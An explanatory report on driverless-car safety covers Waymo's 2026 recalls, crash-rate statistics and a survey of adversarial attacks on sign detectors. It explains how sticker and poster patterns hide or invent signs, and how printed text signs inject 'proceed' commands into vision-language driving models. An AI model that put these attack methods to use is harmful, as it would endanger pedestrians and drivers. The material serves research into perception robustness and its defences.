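On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo describes the defect as slowing but not stopping for such water on higher-speed roads, and says the risk is loss of control.

The car had detected the hazard early enough to respond, but its response was too weak. The right response is difficult to choose because most water on a road is shallow, its depth is hard to judge from the surface, and a car that stops in a 40 mph lane for every large puddle creates the same danger as phantom braking. Slowing down is a reasonable compromise when the depth is uncertain, but it fails if the water is too deep.

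Waymo's interim remedy used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its 3,791 cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. This reduces how often a car encounters deep water but doesn't change how the car decides to respond when it does. In its reply to the filing, NHTSA asked for an amended report describing the final remedy, which Waymo was still developing.

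Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled its software in July 2026 because smoke may confuse its cars (Campbell, 2026, *Zoox Issues Software Recall Because Its Robotaxis May Be Confused By Smoke*). A car will brake for an obstacle that isn't there if it treats smoke as solid, but if it drives into the smoke, it may not detect a fire engine or a person on the other side. Unlike steam from a manhole, smoke often comes from something the car should avoid.

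### Closed ramps and lanes

Waymo's most persistent problem in 2026 was freeway construction. On 11 April one car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and entered a construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. The cars had not recognised the signs, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The closures were planned, so an up-to-date map of roadworks could have alerted the cars before they reached the signs.

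Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and into active construction. Waymo says the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, prioritised avoiding another freeway hazard, or both.

Better recognition of cones would help only in the first case. In the second, the car has the right information but treats a closed lane as the lesser danger, perhaps because that lane looks empty and the next one has traffic. Waymo's update addressed both cases by improving recognition and giving construction zones more weight against other hazards. It also made a car slow down when it might be inside a construction zone, and made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had driven into one. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June and finished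 the update four days later.

Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo's cars were involved in eight more closed-lane incidents, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. On 6 November, Waymo changed its software so that its cars would encounter closed lanes less often. On 9 November, three cars entered freeway lanes that a crew had closed with cones, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates what seem to be the same entries, on US Route 101 near Burlingame, to 5 November. Waymo says none of these incidents led to a collision or injury.

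In a separate incident that week, a Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. Slow police cars are easy to detect as vehicles, but to respond correctly, the car also had to recognize that the officers were closing the road behind them.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. It cited "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" and called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". The ban will last until Waymo shows the department that it has taken effective corrective action, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo then paused freeway driving in its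 other markets too, and that the halt in California was the second there that year.

On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, one over how its driverless cars handle closed lanes and one over how they handle hand signals, each covering all 4,488 cars. By the end of the month it had no final remedy for the closed-lane problem. Taking the cars off freeways is very effective in the meantime, but by doing so Waymo also admits that the June update did not make them reliable around closures.

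### How Waymo compares its crashes with human drivers'

Waymo's latest comparison covers more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). For serious crashes, Waymo gives a reduction of 95%, as Rivers mentions. Both figures come from the same kind of calculation:

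$$\text{reduction} = 1 - \frac{\text{Waymo crashes per mile}}{\text{human crashes per mile}}$$

Waymo's crash rate is fairly well established because the company knows its own mileage and must report its crashes to NHTSA. The rate for human drivers is harder to establish. For an earlier comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo used police-reported crashes from the areas where Waymo operates, left out freeways, and gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. They also raised the human rate of injury crashes to account for those not reported to the police. Both rates include crashes regardless of who caused them.

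The correction for unreported crashes is an estimate, but the result doesn't depend heavily on it. An 82% reduction means Waymo's rate is 18% of the human benchmark. If the true human rate were a third lower than the benchmark, the reduction would still be 73%.

Insurance claims provide a check that is partly independent of Waymo. Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues (2024), a joint team from the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with Swiss Re's data on human drivers. They estimated that human drivers would have had 26 bodily injury claims over that distance, and Waymo had two. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because Waymo would very rarely have had as few as two claims if its true average over that distance were above about seven. Liability claims leave out most crashes that another driver caused, so they come closer to measuring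 Waymo's own mistakes. The study covers less than a tenth of the mileage that Waymo now reports.

The average human crash rate includes drivers who are drunk, tired, speeding or looking at a phone. It is the right comparison for deciding whether more driverless taxis would reduce injuries, but a sober, attentive driver is a harder standard to beat. Comparing crash rates also doesn't show why the cars crash less. Much of the advantage could come from never drinking and rarely speeding, so a fleet could have a low crash rate despite making detection errors that few human drivers would make.

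The evidence is strong that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile on city streets than human drivers do. It is weaker for freeways, where the cars have driven much less. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in late 2025.

### Why a low crash rate can hide repeated failures

A crash rate adds up the risk from every situation a car meets:

$$r = \sum_s f_s \, p_s$$

Here $f_s$ is how often situation $s$ occurs per mile, and $p_s$ is the chance that the car crashes when it does. Freeway lanes closed with cones are rare compared with ordinary intersections, so $f_s$ is small, and $f_s p_s$ adds little to the total even if the cars handle closures badly. Waymo's figure is the sum over all driving, so it is little help in judging how the cars behave at closures, which was the DMV's concern.

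Entering a closed lane counts as a crash only if the car hits something, so none of the 11 incidents in the November recall added to the crash rate. The cars may well have been able to detect any workers in the lane and stop for them, or there may have been nobody in the way. Eleven incidents without a collision can't distinguish between these explanations very well, because even if the true chance of a collision in each incident were one in five, 11 in a row would pass without one about 9% of the time.

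Even if all 11 incidents at construction sites had ended in injury crashes, a regulator that watched only the injury crash rate would have seen almost no change. Suppose human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over some distance and Waymo's cars had 180, a reduction of 82%. Adding 11 crashes brings Waymo's total to 191 and the reduction to 81%.

Similar failures also tend to come in groups. If one human driver misreads a road closure, the next may still get it right, but Waymo's cars run largely the same software, so a closure that misleads one is likely to mislead others. Five Waymo cars entered construction zones in Phoenix on one day, and seven did so in the Bay Area on another. Waymo's first recall, in February 2024, came after two of its cars hit the same badly towed pickup truck within minutes of each other because both had wrongly predicted how it would move.

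This makes raw counts of incidents hard to interpret. Someone could have been hurt in each of the seven entries on 18 May, but all seven may stem from one software fault. The recalled fleet also grew from 672 cars in June 2024 to 4,488 in November 2026, so Waymo would have recorded more incidents over time even if the quality of its software had not changed.

### Failures that have not happened yet

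A long record also limits how common an unseen failure can be. Suppose a certain failure happens at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ per mile. The probability of driving $n$ miles without seeing it is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing none, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

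For 270 million miles, $3/n$ is one failure per 90 million miles. A type of failure that Waymo has never seen could therefore still occur that often, which would mean about three in its next 270 million miles.

If the unseen failure happened once in 90 million miles and killed someone each time, it could by itself cause about as many deaths per mile as human drivers do, since roughly one person dies for every 100 million miles driven in the US. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND similarly calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than the human rate at the time.

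Waymo's record probably supports a weaker limit than one in 90 million miles, because the formula assumes that the software and the driving conditions stay the same. The school bus failure is a counterexample. Waymo found no sign of it in the tens of millions of miles its cars had driven before September 2025, but those miles gave no useful limit because the August software release created the problem. After cars have driven ten million miles on a new release, the limit for any failure it might have introduced is only about one in 3.3 million miles. Simulation and test tracks can add evidence, but only for situations that engineers think to include.

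The limit also applies only to a failure that someone specifies before looking at the data. It can't cover everything that hasn't gone wrong yet, because that list is made by looking at what is missing from the record. This matters because, as the recalls show, the fleet kept producing new kinds of failure long after it had built up a good overall crash rate. Waymo also has to notice a failure to count it. A collision is hard to overlook, but a missed sign on an empty street may give no one a reason to review the recording.

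### Deliberate deception

Neither crash rates nor recalls measure how well a car would resist an attack. In the formula for the crash rate, $f_s$ is the frequency of a situation in ordinary traffic. An attacker chooses a situation with a high $p_s$, such as a stop sign altered to escape detection, and makes it common in one place. Before the attack, that situation may have added nothing to the crash rate, however badly the car would have handled it.

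If a pattern that reliably misleads the software occurs by chance once in a billion miles, the probability that a fleet never encounters it in 270 million miles is $e^{-0.27}$, or about 76%, so the fleet would probably have a clean record. If someone then puts the pattern up beside a busy street, every Waymo car that passes will encounter it, and because the cars share software, several are likely to respond in the same wrong way.

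At construction sites, some of Waymo's cars missed signs and cones that road crews had placed so that drivers would notice them. These failures don't show how often a hidden or misleading signal would succeed either, because the signs and cones were meant to be obvious, and an attack also has to work on the particular cameras, software and map that the car uses.

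## Laboratory attacks on object detectors and sign readers

Since 2017, researchers have put altered signs in front of cameras to test how easily someone could deliberately cause a detection error. In most of these tests, the car only carries the camera, or there is no car at all, and a detector or classifier processes the recorded images by itself. The reported success rates, mostly between about 60% and 99%, therefore apply only to the model.

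### Why a small change can alter the output

A neural network that reads signs turns an image's pixel values into scores, one for each type of sign, and outputs the type with the highest score. Anyone who has the network can calculate how much each score would rise or fall if a given pixel became slightly brighter or darker. An attacker can do this for every pixel at once and change each one in the direction that favors a wrong sign type.

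The changes can be tiny because there are so many of them. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, a common size for sign classifiers, consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose they run from 0 to 1, and changing any one of them by 0.01 shifts a score by 0.001. If all the changes push the same way, the score moves by about 3, which can easily put a different type on top. The same changes in random directions mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.06, so camera noise of that strength usually has no effect. (Real networks don't respond in such simple proportion, so attackers adjust the image in many small steps.)

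On a street, the attacker can change the sign but not the image, and the sign looks different from every distance and angle and in every light. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, dealt with this by searching for a single pattern that works on average over many views:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \lambda\,\lVert M\delta\rVert + \mathbb{E}_{x,T}\Big[J\big(f(x + T(M\delta)),\,y^{*}\big)\Big]$$

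Here $\delta$ is the pattern, $M$ is a mask that confines it to chosen parts of the sign, $f$ is the network and $y^{*}$ is the wrong answer the attacker wants. $J$ measures how far the network's output is from that answer. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over photos $x$ of the sign in different conditions, and $T$ adjusts the pattern to match each photo, for example by rotating it with the sign. The first term keeps the pattern small, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that term. The full version also penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce.

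In *Rogue Signs*, Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018) randomly tilted, resized and brightened digital images of altered signs. These changes defeated about 90% of the alterations made with an older method that had no averaging, but only 3.6% of those made with averaging.

### From altered stop signs to hidden and invented ones

In the best-known result from 2017, a classifier labelled a real stop sign with a few black and white stickers on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. It made this error in all 15 laboratory photos, taken from 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres) away, and in 84.8% of the video frames sampled from a car approaching at up to 20 mph.

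Fifteen photos is a small sample. If the stickers failed one time in six, they would still succeed in all 15 photos about 6% of the time. Some margins were also narrow. In one photo, the network's confidence was 39% for the speed limit sign and 30% for the stop sign.

A bigger limitation is that a classifier only labels an image that already shows one sign, and Eykholt and colleagues cut the sign out of each frame by hand. When they cropped the images more loosely, the network gave the specific wrong label they were aiming for in about 70% of cases, and any wrong label in 90%.

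Two papers from the same year argued that such attacks posed little danger to self-driving cars. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) reports that altered stop signs could fool a detector from particular distances and angles, but not reliably throughout a car's approach. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) found that the 2017 stickers fooled neither of two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN. A detector has to find the sign itself, and the box it draws around the sign shifts slightly each time, which disrupts a pattern designed for neatly cropped images.

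That objection was correct about the attacks of the time, but it did not hold for long. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, attacked YOLO v2, which divides an image into 361 cells and proposes five boxes for each. Hiding a sign means pushing its score below the detection threshold in all 1,805 boxes. They therefore searched for a pattern that lowered the highest stop-sign score among the boxes, while varying the sign's position and size in the scene. The resulting stickers hid a stop sign in 85% of indoor frames and 63.5% of outdoor frames. The team also made stickers that YOLO v2 mistook for stop signs, though those results were preliminary.

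Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, extended both kinds of attack to distances of 25 metres and angles of 60 degrees. Their hiding attack worked better from farther away, succeeding in 89% of frames at 20 to 25 metres but 70% at 10 to 15 metres, because a closer sign gives the detector more detail. Their appearing attack worked best close up, succeeding in more than 98% of frames at 5 to 10 metres on a cloudy day.

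A hiding attack that weakens as the car gets closer can still be dangerous. Even at 36 km/h, a car that first detects a stop sign 10 metres away has to brake very hard to stop at it.

Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, tried four aims against a newer detector, YOLO v5, trained on Chinese traffic signs. They hid a 40 km/h sign, made it register as any other sign, made it register as a 60 km/h sign, and invented a 5 km/h sign. The table compares some of the outdoor video tests. (Sitawarin and colleagues' logos and blank signs are boards that are not traffic signs until the attacker alters them.)

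| Work | Aim | Software | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues, 2017 | Stop sign labelled as 45 mph limit | Classifier, signs cropped by hand | 84.8% |
| Sitawarin and colleagues | Traffic sign labelled as another sign | Shape finder and classifier | 95.7% |
| Sitawarin and colleagues | Logo labelled as a traffic sign | Shape finder and classifier | 56.6% |
| Sitawarin and colleagues | Blank sign labelled as a traffic sign | Shape finder and classifier | 95.2% |
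| Eykholt and colleagues, 2018 | Stop sign hidden | YOLO v2 | 63.5% (stickers), 72.5% (poster) |
| Jia and colleagues | 40 km/h sign hidden | YOLO v5 | 96.5% |
| Jia and colleagues | 5 km/h sign invented | YOLO v5 | 60.5% |
| Jia and colleagues | 40 km/h sign labelled as 60 km/h | YOLO v5 | 92.9% |

These percentages aren't all calculated the same way. Sitawarin and colleagues counted only the frames in which the shape finder had picked out the board, while Jia and colleagues counted every frame for hidden and invented signs. The camera cars also moved slowly, at about 10 mph in Sitawarin's tests and 20 to 30 km/h in Jia's.

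All of these were white-box attacks. To test black-box transfer, Jia and colleagues tried their YOLO v5 patterns on four other detectors. The hiding pattern still worked in 71% to 98% of frames, but the appearing pattern worked in only 12% to 55%. The pattern that turned 40 into 60 worked in 59% and 46% of frames on two detectors and almost never on the other two.

Their explanation is that a hiding pattern only has to destroy a sign's features, which it can do in many ways, while an invented sign has to imitate the features that a particular network responds to. Another network may respond to different features.

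### Generated signs and altered edges

Recent work has made appearing attacks transfer much better. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) use Stable Diffusion, a program that generates pictures from written descriptions, instead of adjusting pixels directly. They steer it towards pictures that a detector labels as a particular sign. A second term in the objective rewards pictures that match the description, such as a board with a ghost painted on it, so that the program doesn't simply draw a stop sign.

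The team printed the pictures as 60-centimetre posters and filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres away, at several angles. YOLO v5, the detector they used to design the posters, reported the false sign at these rates:

| False sign | Sunny | Cloudy | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 85.4% | 74.7% | 47.8% |
| 5 km/h limit | 97.7% | 98.8% | 96.6% |

The stop-sign poster also fooled six detectors that were not used to design it, in 64% to 100% of frames filmed on a sunny day from straight ahead. The lowest rate was for YOLO v4, which reported the sign in every frame within 10 metres but in only 17% of frames at 25 to 30 metres.

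In a digital comparison on 1,000 test images, Zhao and colleagues' appearing attack fooled YOLO v3, the detector it was built for, in 98.6% of images, but its success rate on seven other detectors was between 0.5% and 20.4%. The newer generated pictures had an average success rate of 82.7% across all eight detectors.

Ma and colleagues say they don't fully understand why their pictures transfer so well, but one of their experiments suggests an answer. They generated stop signs with one feature missing and showed them to the detector and to 100 people. Without the word "STOP", only 19% of the human responses identified a stop sign, but the detector still reported one in 82% of cases. Removing the sign's shape lowered the detector's rate to 62%. If most detectors depend heavily on shape and colour, a picture that keeps both but drops the text could fool many of them. The older patterns probably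 exploited quirks of a single network.

In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought the generated images showed a real stop sign, and 41% thought such an image was likely to appear in daily life. That is better than the 12% for Zhao's pattern, but most people still found the pictures odd. A driver who noticed an odd poster might still do nothing about it.

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, altered real signs as little as possible. They added a thin ring along the edge of the sign, covering less than 10% of the image on average, and left the number or symbol in the middle untouched because drivers look there. They aimed to cause any wrong label rather than a specific one. In digital tests on 265 images, the best success rates against four classifiers ranged from 80% to 92%.

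The physical test was much smaller. The researchers printed signs on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, straight on and at 15 degrees to either side. The pattern worked on the classifier it was designed for in 78.3% of photos, and on the other three in 43% to 52%. All four classifiers had labelled the unaltered signs correctly in the same conditions.

The success rate fell with distance, even over this short range. An A4 page is 21 centimetres wide, so a sign that fills it looks as large from 1.5 metres as a 60-centimetre sign does from about 4 metres. A car at 50 km/h covers 4 metres in 0.3 seconds. The researchers also cropped the photos before classifying them, as in the 2017 stop-sign tests, so the result is little evidence of whether a detector would fail on a road.

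### Text that works as an instruction

Some experimental driving systems use a *vision-language model*, a network that takes in images and text and answers in words. Because the model can read, even ordinary text anywhere in the scene may change its answer. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites the SCAM benchmark, in which misleading text reduced the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by 26% on average.

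In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tried this kind of attack on DriveLM, a research system in which a model receives pictures from six cameras, answers a series of questions about the scene, and chooses an action such as braking or turning left. In one scene, the car has stopped while pedestrians cross in front of it, and the attacker adds a readable sign that tells the car to go.

The method uses a second language model to generate short phrases, with feedback on which ones worked. It then searches for the best combination of wording and colours. The attacker doesn't need a copy of the target model, but must be able to query it and must know the questions used in DriveLM.

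On the images used in the search, the signs succeeded 81.8% of the time with GPT-4o and 54.7% with InternVL, a smaller model whose weights are public. The InternVL figure overstates the signs' effect, because on a separate set of images the model gave the attacker's answer 33% of the time without a sign and 51% with one, a difference of 18 percentage points. On the same set, GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer 2% of the time without a sign and 82% with one.

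Burbano and colleagues think the attack worked better on GPT-4o because that model is better at reading text. If so, a more capable model isn't necessarily safer against this attack. Both are general-purpose models from 2024 without special training for driving, so the exact rates may not apply to newer or more specialised systems.

The choice of words generally mattered more than how the sign looked. In a separate task where a drone had to find a police car, a badly chosen word in the best colours never fooled GPT-4o, while well-chosen phrases in plain black and white did so 87% of the time. For InternVL, the figures were 41% and 85%. Appearance could still matter, as in DriveLM, where a "Proceed" sign failed in one colour scheme and worked in another. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked in individual examples, which could make such an attack harder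 for bystanders to notice.

The team then printed the signs and tested them with a small robot car whose path was blocked by another robot. Without a sign, GPT-4o gave the command to proceed in 4% of photos. This rose to 88% with a sign on the other robot and 93% with a sign beside it. These figures measure commands given in response to photos, not collisions. One of the model's written explanations mentioned that moving forward could cause a collision, but cited the words "PROCEED ONWARD" as evidence that it was safe.

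Text in a scene can also cause harm by delaying a model's answer rather than changing it. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies text that makes a model reason for longer, which slows the robot down. In a car, a correct answer that comes too late would have much the same effect as a late detection.

### How well defences hold up

The simplest defence is to blur, compress or otherwise filter the camera image before the detector processes it, which may destroy the pattern. Ma and colleagues tested five such filters on their generated signs. At high strength, four of them reduced the attack's success, but none stopped it completely. Patterns designed to work at a distance and in bad light will often survive some blurring too.

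Other defences look for suspicious patches and remove them. Ma's team tested three and found a clear trade-off between stopping the attack and detecting real signs. With NAPGuard, the detector still found 97% of real signs, but the attack succeeded 83% of the time, about as often as without a defence. NutNet cut the attack's success rate to 44%, but the detector then found only 4% of real signs, which is far worse for safety than most attacks. With SAC, the attack succeeded 58% of the time.

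A fourth defence, ContraNet, checks whether an image's overall meaning fits the label. It caught the generated signs without text but missed those with text, even when people could not read it. The signs were not designed to evade these particular defences. An attacker who knew which defence a car used could include it in the search, so the defences would probably be less effective in practice.

Discarding low-confidence labels offers little protection against such attacks. Sitawarin and colleagues started with a logo that their classifier labelled as a bicycle-crossing sign with a confidence of 0.59, low enough for the system to discard the label. After they altered the logo, the classifier labelled it as a stop sign with a confidence of 1.0.

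Developers can also train the network on altered images with the correct labels, which is called *adversarial training*. This tends to help against the kinds of changes used in training, but it often reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary images. A different kind of change may still work, so how robust a network appears depends heavily on the attack used to test it. *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024), which explores changing the signs themselves, compared four physical attacks. A multi-sticker variant of the 2017 sticker attack beat the three established ones, so the paper reports its models' robustness against that variant. Testing only against the older attacks would have made the defence look better than it was.

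*Certified defences* avoid this problem because a proof covers every possible pattern up to a certain size. In one common design, the software classifies many small windows of the image separately and takes a vote. Suppose there are 100 windows, and a sticker of the permitted size can touch at most 15 of them. At worst, it moves 15 votes from the right answer to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by 30. If the vote was 70 to 20, no such sticker can change the result.

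The proof doesn't apply if the sticker is larger than assumed or if a poster replaces the whole sign. It also doesn't help against most appearing attacks, because the attacker supplies the entire object and the other windows have no correct sign to vote for.

Text attacks are even harder to filter out, because a car sometimes has to follow written instructions, such as a sign held up by a road worker. Burbano and colleagues point out that a car on a public street can't check the identity of everyone who holds up a sign, and that filtering out all text would remove information the car needs. They propose that the system judge whether an instruction makes sense in the situation, but leave testing defences to future work.

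### What a success rate per frame leaves out

A car doesn't act on each frame separately, so the same success rate can have very different effects for hidden and invented signs. Jia and colleagues measured a 96.5% success rate for hiding. A car at 25 km/h covers the last 30 metres to the sign in 4.3 seconds, or 43 frames at ten frames per second. If the attack's failures occur at random, the chance that the sign stays hidden in all 43 frames is $0.965^{43}$, or about 22%. At the 72.5% that Eykholt's team measured for their poster in 2018, the chance is about one in a million.

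Wang and colleagues found that sign readers in cars on the market commonly store a sign after detecting it once. Such a reader will almost certainly register a fake sign that fools it in only 60% of frames, and will probably still detect a real sign that an attack hides in 90% of frames.

Failures cluster at certain distances, so a pattern might hide a sign perfectly until the car is 15 metres away and then stop working. An average over all frames can't show whether this is dangerous, which depends on the car's speed. Trackers that wait for several detections in a row would also reject some false signs that flicker in and out.

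Hiding a stop sign from the camera may achieve nothing if the car has a detailed map that already includes the sign. An invented sign would conflict with the map, but the car can't safely ignore it, since the map may be out of date. Lidar can't resolve this conflict because the poster is a real, solid board. Lidar is more useful against an invented pedestrian, which it would measure as flat.

The planner may also block some errors. If a separate program checks each path for collisions, it should reject a command to drive into people, whatever is written on a sign. It would be less likely to reject a wrong turn into an empty street.

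An attack that fools a detector in most images can therefore have no effect on how the car drives. Zhao and colleagues' invented stop sign fooled its target detector in 98.6% of test images, but when Ma and colleagues put it into a driving simulator, the car didn't stop for it in any of ten runs. The system detected the sign only at close range, too late to affect the car's decision.

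## Experiments that follow an error through the whole driving system

The simulated car that ignored an invented stop sign was in a *closed-loop test*, where the software's decisions move the car and so affect the next sensor reading. In an *open-loop test*, the software processes a recording, so the next image is the same whether or not the software decides to brake.

An error can look milder or worse in a closed-loop test, where the car's actions affect what happens next, than in a recording. If the detector places a stopped van too far away for half a second, the planner can brake harder once the detector corrects the position. Recordings can't show this correction, which is one reason Kaul and colleagues do not offer their scores as a substitute for closed-loop tests. But a car that has failed to slow down also has less room to recover than the recorded car did.

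A few teams let the software drive a real car on a private road, but most use a simulator. Many also skip the simulated sensors and use *fault injection*. They corrupt the simulator's own list of objects (by deleting a car, say, or reporting it late) and pass the result to the rest of the software. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) uses this method to imitate attacks, changing the predicted distance to the car ahead by amounts that earlier attacks had achieved. Fault injection makes thousands of runs practical, but it shows only what an error would do, not how often a real detector makes it.

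### Random errors

*ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) tested two complete driving systems, NVIDIA's DriveAV and Baidu's open-source Apollo. The researchers ran 5,000 experiments over several weeks, corrupting values at random in the processor or in the driving software's outputs. None of these faults made the car unsafe. About 2% of the single-bit faults disturbed the commands to the car's controls, but the car recovered every time. Another 7% of the faults crashed or froze the software, which counts as a total failure.

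The systems recalculated their view of the road 60 to 100 times a second, so a brief fault rarely lasted long enough to affect braking. Kalman filters and the control program smoothed out much of the remaining error. In many scenes, there was also nothing nearby to hit.

The team then searched for harmful faults on purpose. They defined a safety margin

$$\delta = d_{\text{safe}} - d_{\text{stop}}$$

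where $d_{\text{safe}}$ is the distance to the nearest obstacle in the car's path and $d_{\text{stop}}$ is the distance the car needs to stop with comfortable braking. A statistical model of the driving system predicted which faults would turn a positive margin negative. Simulating all 98,400 faults on their list would have taken 615 days. The search picked out 561 in under four hours, and 460 of those proved hazardous when the team simulated them. All 460 belonged to just 68 of 7,200 scenes. In one example, another car had just cut in at 33.5 m/s (75 mph), which reduced the margin from 20 metres to 2. A fault that tripled the throttle command at that moment caused a crash.

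Good timing accounts for only part of the difference between the chosen faults, of which 460 in 561 were hazardous, and the random ones, of which none in 5,000 were. The chosen faults set a value to its minimum or maximum, while many of the random ones were probably milder. If the random faults had all come from the same list as the chosen ones, about 23 of the 5,000 should have been hazardous.

Those experiments covered faults anywhere in the system. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025) covers only perception errors, in 18,356 simulated runs of one situation. A self-driving car must cross a one-way street on which five cars with right of way approach at up to 54 km/h. Its control program predicts the gaps in this traffic and adjusts the self-driving car's speed to arrive during one of them. Without injected errors, about 1% of the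 runs ended in a collision.

| Injected error | Odds of a collision, compared with no injected error |
|---|---|
| Missed car | 5.2 times |
| Blind strip, 40 to 60 degrees wide | 4.9 times |
| All positions rotated by 5 to 25 degrees | 2.5 times |
| Phantom car | 2.2 times |
| Delay of 0.29 or 0.58 seconds | 1.8 times |
| All distances wrong by the same factor | 1.5 times (possibly chance) |

The averages hide large differences within each row. A delay of 0.29 seconds, in which a car at 54 km/h travels about 4 metres, had no measurable effect on collisions. A delay of 0.58 seconds, or about 9 metres, tripled the odds. Rotating all positions 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds by seven, but rotating them to the left had no measurable effect. Missing or inventing the first car in the line multiplied the odds by six, while doing the same with the third car cut them to about a quarter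 of normal. Nascimento and colleagues attribute such differences to the layout of this crossing, so the ranking in the table could change at another one.

With an error probability of 1% or 5%, collisions were no more frequent than without errors, but at 50% the odds of a collision were 8.5 times as high. In half of the set-ups, the software randomly determined whether to inject an error in every cycle of about 15 milliseconds. In the other half, it did so once at the start, and the error then lasted for the whole run or never appeared. These set-ups had more collisions, even though only about 18% of their runs contained any injected error. Roughly an estimated 15% to 20% of the runs with a lasting error ended in a collision.

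Another reported result doesn't hold up. The smallest gap between the cars is said to have shrunk from 8.6 to 7.0 metres on average when errors were possible. In the group with lasting errors, the average fell by 1.73 metres. If only 18% of those runs contained an error, the gap in them would have had to shrink by 9.5 metres on average, more than the original 8.6 metres. Something else must have differed between the runs with and without the injection program. The collision figures look sounder, because at low error probabilities they match the runs without errors.

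The errors in this study were also inserted after the perception software, where no tracker could smooth them out. A complete system would probably have tolerated more of the brief ones.

### Hidden stop signs at which the car still stopped

By 2023, almost all the evidence on hiding attacks still came from testing detection models on their own. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested the most effective attack for each of four detectors in a complete driving system. These included attacks by Eykholt's, Zhao's and Jia's teams. None of the original code was available, so Wang and Luo's team rebuilt two of the attacks and printed images that Zhao's team had shared. Their version of Eykholt's attack hid the sign in 61.0% of frames, close to the 63.5% originally reported.

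The researchers printed the signs at full size, stood them at the roadside and filmed them with a phone at distances from 45 metres down to 4. Earlier teams had often moved the camera straight towards the sign, which a car in its lane does not do. The footage gave a detection rate for each of nine distance ranges. The simulator then removed the sign from the detector's results at random, using the rate measured for the car's current distance. The rest of the system consisted of a Kalman-filter tracker, Apollo's lane-following planner, and control programs, one of them from the driver assistance system OpenPilot.

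The simulated car approached at 25, 30 and 35 mph, ten times at each speed. It never drove through the stop sign, although the attack on the detector YOLO v2 had a success rate of 71% and the average across all attacks was about 45%. The detection rates for YOLO v2 show why:

| Distance | Clean sign | Original attack | Redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90% | 34% |
| 10–15 m | 71% | 76% | 12% |
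| 15–20 m | 31% | 35% | 0% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 25–45 m | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 71% is an average over all nine distance ranges. In the five ranges from 20 metres outwards, the attack scored nearly 100%, but the detector could not find a clean sign at those distances either. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the clean one.

At 25 mph, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 10 metres to stop. Under every attack, the tracker picked up the sign before the car got that close, and a few missed frames afterwards did not make it drop the sign. Zhao's attack on YOLO v3 failed in the same way. At 30 mph the braking distance is about 15 metres, and when the car was just over that distance from the sign, the detector still found it in 90% of frames.

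### Designing the attack around the car

A hiding attack only needs to work between the distance at which the detector can first find an unaltered sign and the distance at which the car can no longer stop at the line. Wang and colleagues therefore optimised their patterns only for the sizes at which the sign appears within that range. Earlier attacks had optimised for sizes chosen without regard to braking or tracking. In a simulated comparison, patterns optimised for a narrow range of sizes (30 to 100 pixels) had an average success rate of 70%, against 52% for a broad range (30 to 416 pixels).

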